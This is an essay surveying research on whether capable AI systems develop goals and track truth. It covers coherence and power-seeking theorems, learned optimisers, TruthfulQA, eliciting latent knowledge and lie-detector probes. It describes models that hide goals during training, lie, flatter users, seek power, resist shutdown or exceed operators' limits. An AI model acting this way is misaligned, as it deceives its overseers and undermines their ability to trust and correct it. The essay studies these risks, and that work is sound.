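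By the same construction, the trading program was rational to spend its £3 if it values histories that contain circular trades. Drexler similarly notes that a system that never acts, one that values all outcomes equally and one that acts only once can all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. We can infer little about behaviour from the theorem without an assumption about what the system cares about, such as how much metal and money it has at the end of the day.

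Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it still makes some behaviour more likely. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact series of purchases. But if the program contains some mechanism that favours saving the user money, it has a reason to change its policy. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and competitors that waste less have an advantage.

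Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed on average. If a system treats a red ball as worth anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing circular trades. It then has much the same preferences and wastes less. She doesn't know how strong this tendency is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. The tendency may not affect a system that has nothing like preferences.

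In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. He argues that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent risks needless losses unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and a money pump works only under further assumptions about how the agent trades.

Thornley mainly disputes completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

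Suppose this agent has the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent that accepted both offers would lose a dollar. It can avoid this by following a rule: never choose anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Because it gave up the egg and the dollar together, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

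This agent avoids the money pump without maximising expected utility. It still favours some outcomes over others, since it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Thornley's argument therefore counts more against a particular mathematical model of advanced agents than against the idea that they will have goals.

Some of the theorems Thornley reviews do concern losses, but they apply to beliefs. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.20 to get £1 back. Probabilities that obey the usual rules can't be exploited this way. This is a reason for a predictor to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't give the predictor a goal, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

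The coherence argument also requires the premise that the system cares about outcomes in the world. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could make this true, because it rewards results and so tends to penalise waste. The argument then supports the claim that such training is likely to produce systems with goals, but it offers little reason to expect goals in a system that only predicts.

### Planners inside predictors

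Training a system only to predict might still produce a planner. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues analysed how learned planners could arise. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search for network settings that perform well, and they point out that the resulting network might contain another search, with an objective that differs from the one used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who plan for many other things.

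An internal search would help a predictor when the possible cases are too varied to memorise. Suppose a network must predict the routes taxi drivers take in a city with 1,000 junctions, which allow 999,000 combinations of start and destination. A network with limited memory may do better to store the road map and search it for a good route, as a driver would. The search would also work for journeys that never appeared in the training data. If taxis only ever made the same ten journeys, memorising them would take less memory. A search also takes time, so a network that must answer instantly may have to rely on rules of thumb.

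OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 is some evidence that training only to predict text can produce abilities of this kind. Gwern thought the danger of planners inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents.

But a network can work out a driver's plan without having a destination of its own. In the taxi example, the network searches for a route that suits the driver and reports it as its prediction. A predictor with its own goal would search for the answer that would bring about some result in the world. When the training data are fixed records of past journeys, this second kind of search doesn't improve accuracy, because no answer can change where the taxis went. It also uses memory and computing time. Drexler argues that if training penalises using these resources, it will tend to remove abilities the task doesn't need, much as racing cars are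 designed without room for passengers.

A predictor whose answers affect the events it is scored on could improve its score by steering those events. Gwern notes that navigation apps change traffic patterns because drivers follow their directions. If a developer trained such an app on how often its forecasts of traffic jams came true, the app could improve its score by sending cars to the places where it had forecast jams.

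Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which a network with a long-term goal performs well during training to prevent the developers from changing that goal. It could be as accurate as an ordinary predictor, so the developers could not tell the two apart by their training scores. But the network would first have to acquire such a goal, and training on fixed records does not directly reward having one. Learned optimisation is therefore a good reason to expect capable predictors to have planning abilities, but a much weaker reason to expect them to plan in pursuit of their own goals.

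### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gave a more mathematical treatment of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In a simple case, a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the reward for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 chance that the machine does best by staying on. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance rises to 99/100.

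Turner and colleagues proved more general results for agents that move through a set of states and collect rewards over time. Tarsney considers any finite tree of choices and chance events, with at least three possible outcomes and any utility function over them. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that in many situations the agent's options can't be completely ranked by power, so the idea won't always predict what an agent will do. The idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

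Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doesn't count power among them, and that David Thorstad denies that the earlier theorems strongly support worries about catastrophe. The result at the fork also depends heavily on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Developers don't choose goals that way. A machine they had successfully trained to value being switched off on request would take the single outcome, however many others were available.

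Like Omohundro's argument, these theorems start with an agent, so they cannot show that capability creates one. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption and doubts that coherence arguments justify it. In the fork example, four equal rewards have probability zero under the random draw, so the draw leaves out machines that don't favour any outcome.

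## 2020 to 2024: language models, and what is said versus what is true

The training that made GPT-3 good at imitating agents also made it good at imitating people who are wrong. Researchers could therefore use language models to examine the truth claim in practice, by asking whether a system that learns from human text picks up the facts behind it, and whether it then reports those facts.

### Why predicting text rewards both facts and falsehoods

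During pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits for each word it predicts, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 80% of texts that begin "If you break a mirror" go on to promise bad luck, and 20% say that nothing will happen. The average penalty is about 0.72 bits for a model that matches those percentages, but about 5.3 bits for one that gives the true continuation 99% and the superstition 1%. So when most writers are wrong, training pushes the model towards their mistake.

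The model can predict text even better by working out from earlier sentences who is writing, such as a physicist or a fortune teller. Training it to predict text therefore rewards it for learning what different kinds of writers say.

Knowing the facts often helps a language model predict text too. Suppose a laboratory report says that an engineer cooled an alloy to minus 40 degrees and struck it. The next words depend on what the metal did, so a model that knows how such alloys behave will predict them better. Facts even help a model predict what liars say. A suspect with a false alibi will avoid mentioning where he really was, so a model that has worked out where he was can better predict what he will leave out.

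But pretraining rewards a model for using such knowledge only where it helps to predict the writer's words. Even a model with a perfect grasp of physics would predict claims about bad luck on a forum for the superstitious. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) attributes such falsehoods to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, and concludes that making models larger probably won't solve the problem.

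### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested how often models repeat human misconceptions, and distinguished two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned something well enough. GPT-3, for example, answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, an error that better learning would fix. The other is that some false answers are common in the training text, so better learning makes the model more likely to give them. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods.

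TruthfulQA tests language models with 817 questions on 38 topics, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The first 437 were selected because the largest GPT-3 model did not consistently answer them correctly. The other 380 were written without being tested on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truthfulness by always replying "No comment". TruthfulQA therefore also measures whether each answer is informative.

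| | Best model (GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

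Lin and colleagues selected questions in a way that disadvantaged the largest GPT-3 model, so its score is weak evidence of a trend. But they found the same pattern in model families they had not used to select questions. Larger models also did better on ordinary trivia questions in the same format, which suggests that the misconceptions caused their lower scores on the original questions.

The trend of larger models scoring lower did not last. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models trained with different methods, which scored higher but still well below the human participant. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before its later training, and much better after training on human ratings. Most of the improvement came from changing what the training rewarded.

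A high score on TruthfulQA is only weak evidence that a model works out the truth for itself. The reference answers come from public sources such as Wikipedia, and well-informed raters can recognise the misconceptions it tests. A model could get every question right by giving the answers those raters would give, instead of those the average writer on the web would give.

### Truthful and honest systems

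A false answer can come from a mistaken belief or from a failure to report a correct one. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate these problems with three definitions, which apply to every statement S:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

Suppose two systems both tell an engineer that an alloy is safe at minus 40 degrees, when it actually cracks. The first system believes what it says, so it is honest but deluded. The second believes that the alloy cracks, so on this point it is undeluded but dishonest. Only the first needs better evidence about the alloy. The truth claim is mainly about whether capable systems will be undeluded, but people who want to rely on a system's answers also need it to be honest.

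The engineer can check whether a system is truthful by testing the alloy, but checking whether it is honest requires finding out what it believes, and it may be unclear whether it has beliefs at all. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. They also describe a possibility they call strategic delusion, in which training that rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood produces a system that sincerely believes the falsehood.

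"Truthful AI" defines an AI "lie" without referring to belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. This is close to the opposite of truth-tracking, because the system would probably have said the same thing if the facts had been different, but would have said something else if its interests had been different.

Any standard of truthfulness needs someone to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that do this. That danger is much greater for claims about the minimum wage than for claims about the alloy.

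### The guarded diamond

How to get a system to report what it knows became a research problem of its own in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a perfect fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

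To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent what the thief does. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, even though nobody watching the video could tell. The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, then hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

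Christiano and colleagues show why this might fail by comparing two possible reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

| Event | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
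| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera (training) | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake (after training) | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same score, and the developers cannot tell from it which one they have built. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it predicts those mistakes too.

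Making the reporter more capable does not favor either method, because it gets better at both translating accurately and predicting what people will believe.

Developers could try to make the labels better instead. For example, someone could tamper with the camera and label the case according to what they had done. A reporter that predicted an ordinary viewer's beliefs would get such cases wrong, but one that predicted the beliefs of a viewer who checked for every trick a person could think of might still get them right. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the same problem would remain wherever the predictor relied on something that neither people nor their assistants understood.

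Another idea is to favour the simpler reporter, but this may stop selecting the honest one as the predictor becomes more capable. Suppose simulating a person's reasoning takes 1,000 lines of code, and translating from a predictor that represents the vault as a collection of solid objects takes 100. A preference for short programs would then select the translator, which is the honest reporter. A more capable predictor might represent the vault as atoms or fields, and translating from that could take 10,000 lines. Simulating the person would still take 1,000, so the same preference would now select the human simulator.

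Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. But the simulator could find shortcuts too. For example, once a thief has tampered with the camera, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before working out whether the thief will take it.

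These examples describe ways training could fail but don't show that failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, and thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate. The tie also depends on labels that come from human judgement. If the developers could open the vault and test the diamond even when nobody suspected a theft, the human simulator would lose points, which is part of the appeal of training on answers that can be checked. An engineer can test an alloy directly, but nobody can check the effect of a minimum wage that way.

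### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues tried to identify the knowledge in a model without using human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Each time, it records the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the words themselves make less difference. Finally, it trains a probe, a small program that turns activations into a probability that the answer is correct. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises the average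 of

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The method doesn't show which of its two groups of answers is true, so they scored it with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

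Burns and colleagues also tried to induce wrong answers by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, even though the result looks like a model encoding the truth without stating it.

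### Why consistency does not identify truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss function by detecting a feature other than truth. Any feature that divides the questions into two groups will do, such as whether a film review mentions a banana. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the review mentions one, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The consistency and confidence terms of the loss are then both zero for every question, even though the probe detects only whether the review mentions a banana.

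The proof shows that such a probe exists, but training might not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many identified the added word every time. In another test, the prompt described an expert called Alice, whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues add that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

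A third test avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies but did well on other topics.

Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting web text requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A model might represent the opinions of several schools of economists on the minimum wage, each internally consistent. A search for consistency could find any of these but could not show which was right.

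Training a probe on labelled true and false statements gets round this difficulty only where people know the answers. Even then, the probe may learn something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. When they changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

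Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that a system can often achieve other aims better by tracking the truth, and that experiments will have to show whether language models do so. Their results count against particular ways of reading a model's beliefs, but are only weak evidence about whether it has any.

### Lie detectors up to 2026

Other researchers looked for signs of lying in a model's behaviour. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for patterns in the answers. The detector was trained only on examples from GPT-3.5 when it had been instructed to lie, but it also worked on other models, including some trained to lie.

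Researchers have since questioned what such detectors measure. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) finds that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, as a car dealer might by saying that a car passed its last inspection without mentioning that this was six years ago. A probe that looks for false statements would miss this kind of deception.

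Lie detectors are also hard to test. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and establishing that already requires some way to detect lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

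They therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs showed in their written reasoning. One had learned to believe that its user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked directly about her gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that she was female but answered that it had no information about it.

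Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 other models that were told to lie about facts they knew. All four tended to work better on more capable models. They then tried the detectors on their 13 trained models, where guessing would score 0.50. Three of the detectors relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers. Their median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. The fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning showed they were lying.

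Results from models instructed to lie suggest that the difference between truth and falsehood may become easier to find as models improve. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. People therefore can't yet use these detectors to settle a question whose answer they don't know.

### Training on approval

Human ratings can also reward a model for telling people what they already think, which is known as sycophancy. Suppose 30% of users hold a mistaken belief, and every user approves only of answers that match their own belief. A model that always tells the truth wins approval from 70% of users, while one that works out what each user believes and agrees with it wins approval from all of them. Training on these ratings therefore favours the second model, even though no user asked for flattery. Like the human simulator,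 this model says what a person would believe, but it works from the user's opinion instead of the video.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in that test. Sharma and colleagues also found that, in human ratings of the kind developers use in training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning stage they studied, so ratings are probably not the only cause.

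More capable models still had the problem in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the other rewards that limited sycophancy.

In 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. People can misjudge such actions too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were wrong. In the team's experiments, participants who talked to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to make amends.

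These results show that ability alone had not made the models' answers independent of the user's opinion. They don't show whether the models had worked out who was at fault, because a model that has worked out that a user is wrong can still agree with them. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to correct the problem.

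## 2021 to 2026: what success at long tasks implies about goals and knowledge

### Models that portray agents

By 2022 language models could write working code and answer questions in dozens of fields, yet they showed little sign of having goals of their own. A model would plan a smuggling run if a user asked for one, then help just as readily if the user asked how customs officers could stop it. Anyone who expected goals to develop along with ability had to explain why models would help either side.

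In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a model trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a wolf hunting a deer just as they govern a falling rock, but the laws themselves have no goal of catching the deer. Janus called such a model a simulator. A character in a story it generates may have a goal and plan skilfully to reach it, but the model will write that the plan fails if that is how such stories usually go.

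Pretraining does not reward a model for steering conversations towards repetitive text, which is easy to predict, or for resisting interruption, because the model's output never affects what it sees next. We would expect both behaviours if accurate prediction were the model's goal. Janus concluded that a predictor can portray agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own, without sharing their goals.

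Whether a goal belongs to the network or to the character it portrays matters less to someone the model harms. If a model portraying a thief transfers money out of a person's bank account, that person loses the money either way. The comparison with physics also fits pretraining better than later training. Training on human ratings gives a chatbot a fairly stable character, and the network might then take on some of that character's goals.

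### What training to act does to prediction

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at predicting text, which should not happen if prediction and agency are a single ability. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the original text predictors from two model families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had trained further to please human raters. Across nine collections of text, the assistants consistently predicted worse, even when the text came from conversations with chatbots. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both versions on more text of each kind.

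The assistants were much better than the original models at predicting their own text. They gave the most likely next word an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten words or word fragments appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to the same prompt. The researchers call these repeated passages anchor spans and suggest that they keep a long answer on course, as an outline would.

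Li and colleagues think this trade-off may be fundamental. An agent can plan only if it can rely on its own later actions, so it benefits from making them predictable. But a predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty about what people might write. A network of fixed size would then have to get worse at predicting text to get better at planning, and vice versa.

The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. They cover only two old families of models, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. Writing a well-organised answer is also very different from pursuing a goal in the world. But the results count against the idea that a model becomes an agent simply by getting better at prediction.

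Text from the original models tended to drift, because one odd word made the next more likely to be odd. Even without this effect, a text with a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each word has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere in 1,000 words. To complete long tasks, a system must therefore either almost never make mistakes or be able to recover from them, and recovering from mistakes is part of what it means to be goal-directed.

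### Ngo and Yudkowsky on plans for hard problems

In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated the link between ability and goals. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to solve extremely hard problems must be good at searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He thought this search would make the system both useful and dangerous. Ngo suggested that a system might work out how someone could reach a goal without itself having that goal, and might propose plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Karnofsky, that the plan itself could be dangerous if people could not check its effects.

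That reply doesn't show that the adviser has a goal. A stronger objection to Ngo's suggestion is that for many hard tasks, nobody can write out the whole plan in advance.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, illustrated this with chess. A chess program can't print all its moves at the start of a game, because they depend on what the opponent does. Research plans similarly depend on the results of experiments. If each experiment has ten possible results, a complete plan for 20 successive experiments needs 10^20 branches. Keeping the planner running and showing it each result as it comes in takes far less computation. Soares concluded that a planner of this kind must either be consulted at every step or give advice that amounts to "run a planner". He thought calling it an oracle would then offer false comfort, since people would be carrying out moves they didn't understand.

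### Soares's behavioural definition of wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) answered people who saw the docility of language models as evidence against the agency claim. He pointed out that these models also failed at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and argued that their docility and this failure were more or less the same fact.

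In his argument, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to describe one as having that goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. By the same test, a chess program wants checkmate if it wins however its opponent plays.

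Long real-world tasks involve obstacles that no plan anticipates, and a system that switched targets whenever it met one would rarely reach its original target. Soares inferred that reliable success requires a system that keeps returning to some target, which is what he means by wanting. He thought that success at such tasks without any increase in wanting would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise".

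Soares's second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, was that an AI's target need not be the one that training rewarded. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he compared training to evolution, and he cited birth control as evidence that humans had never been pursuing descendants as such. An AI might similarly learn a mix of goals that led to high scores during training but to something else afterwards. By then it would be good at overcoming obstacles, including people who tried to switch it off.

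The first claim is nearly true by definition. Completing a long task in an unpredictable world means reaching a target despite obstacles, so anything that does it reliably has wants in Soares's sense. This makes the claim hard to deny, but it also limits what follows from it. A system that has kept one target since its training is much more worrying than one that takes on a new target every morning, yet both can satisfy the definition.

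In a later review of the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the basic link but said that it was not new. Language models don't try hard to reach distant goals, which reassures people worried about AI and disappoints people who want an AI that can run a company. Changing the models so that they do try hard would remove the reassurance. But Byrnes listed several ways the outcome could still be safe. A system might also want to act with integrity, and that desire might win when it conflicts with wanting to complete the task. It might not want to complete the task enough to betray people. Or people might keep themselves involved in decisions and not build such systems at all.

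### Whether the goal is only what the prompt supplies

Paul Christiano objected that Soares had conflated two kinds of wanting. A model might give good advice about how to bring about X and revise that advice whenever something goes wrong. Christiano's test is to ask the same model how to bring about Y. If its advice about Y is just as good, the model may only be good at working out which actions lead to which results. The user can change such a model's goal by typing a different one, whereas arguments about the dangers of AI depend on people being unable to control what the system wants.

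Suppose an automated laboratory is told to find an alloy that survives at minus 40 degrees. When its freezer breaks, it books time on another, so it wants the alloy in Soares's sense. The next day its owner asks for an alloy that cracks at minus 40, to use in a safety device, and the laboratory pursues that just as persistently. Its goal on each day came from the request. If it instead falsified its results on both days because its training had rewarded impressive reports, it would have a goal that changing the request would not remove.

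Asking the planner for advice at every step, as Soares thought necessary, does not by itself give the planner a lasting goal either. One commenter imagined training an AI to work on a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work by how much it seemed to help. Training would then reward work that looked useful to the rater, without directly rewarding the final result, and the project might still get done. The commenter conceded that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, though training on six-month results would be very expensive.

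Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, defended Soares. He agreed that prompts and scaffolds could supply an agent's goals, but said that an agent with such goals still wanted something, and that whether people could see and control what it wanted was a separate question. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people deliberately wrote the goals of the language-model agents of the time into prompts and scaffolds, and could read the agents' intermediate steps. He warned that this might change if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

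Christiano had a similar worry. He expected a model that earned high reward in many different settings to want reward, or something that reliably went with it, and he expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent. So the participants disagreed less about the future than they seemed to. Christiano and Greenblatt rejected the view that long tasks require a model to have lasting goals of its own, but both thought some ways of training could produce such goals.

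### A forecast about novels

Alexander Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, asked for predictions that could separate Soares's view from its rivals and offered some of his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which novel was which, or an AI that usually agreed with such people. If this happened, he was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these imply a chance of about 60% that tool-like systems would pass the test.

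Nobody can properly score the 85% forecast, because it applies only if AI passed the test with novels, and no comparison of whole novels on those terms seems to have appeared by the deadline. Turner also admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. A critic replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about that definition.

Turner's broader expectations were partly right. AI systems now complete far longer tasks than they did in 2023, particularly in software, and they usually take their assignments from a prompt, as he expected. But he also expected most agency to come from the scaffold rather than the model. Developers have since used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train models directly on tasks with many steps, so some of the agents' persistence now comes from the model itself. In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond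 limits their operators had set. These developments fit Greenblatt's warning better than they fit either Soares's or Turner's full position.

### What a general agent must know

Soares argued that success at long tasks implies goals, while Richens, Abel and colleagues argued in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it implies knowledge. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, a representation that can be used to predict the results of actions.

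Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and always observes its current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually. A longer one might be to reach the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher at the next step and then return to the charging point. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

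A bounded goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and chooses actions according to that goal and what has happened so far. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

Here π ranges over all policies (rules for choosing actions), and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If the best policy reaches a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require consistent preferences or a particular method of choosing actions, so it avoids Thornley's objections to coherence arguments.

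Richens and colleagues proved that someone who gives the agent suitable goals and watches what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals the agent can handle (n) | Maximum error in the estimate of P |
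|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

At a depth of 11, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.74, so we learn little about the action. At a depth of 1,001, the estimate must be within about two percentage points of the truth. At that depth, even an agent only a tenth as successful as the best policy (δ = 0.9) would let us estimate the probability to within about seven percentage points. An agent with any guaranteed success at very long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about its environment.

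This requirement may not cover rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of starting a fire, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 could satisfy the definition even if its implied estimate of that risk was wrong by almost 0.005, about five times the true probability. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the agent has learned nothing about the fire.

### How either-or choices reveal a probability

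The proof makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever rings a bell 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this rate gives the agent a goal with two ways to succeed. The agent can press a red button and then get at most r rings from ten pulls, or press a green button and then get more than r. The best agent presses the button for the more likely result.

If r is 6, the chance of at most six rings is 35% and of more than six is 65%, so the agent presses green. If r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it presses red. The observer can tell from the change from green to red that the median number of rings is seven, so the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. Using more pulls narrows the range.

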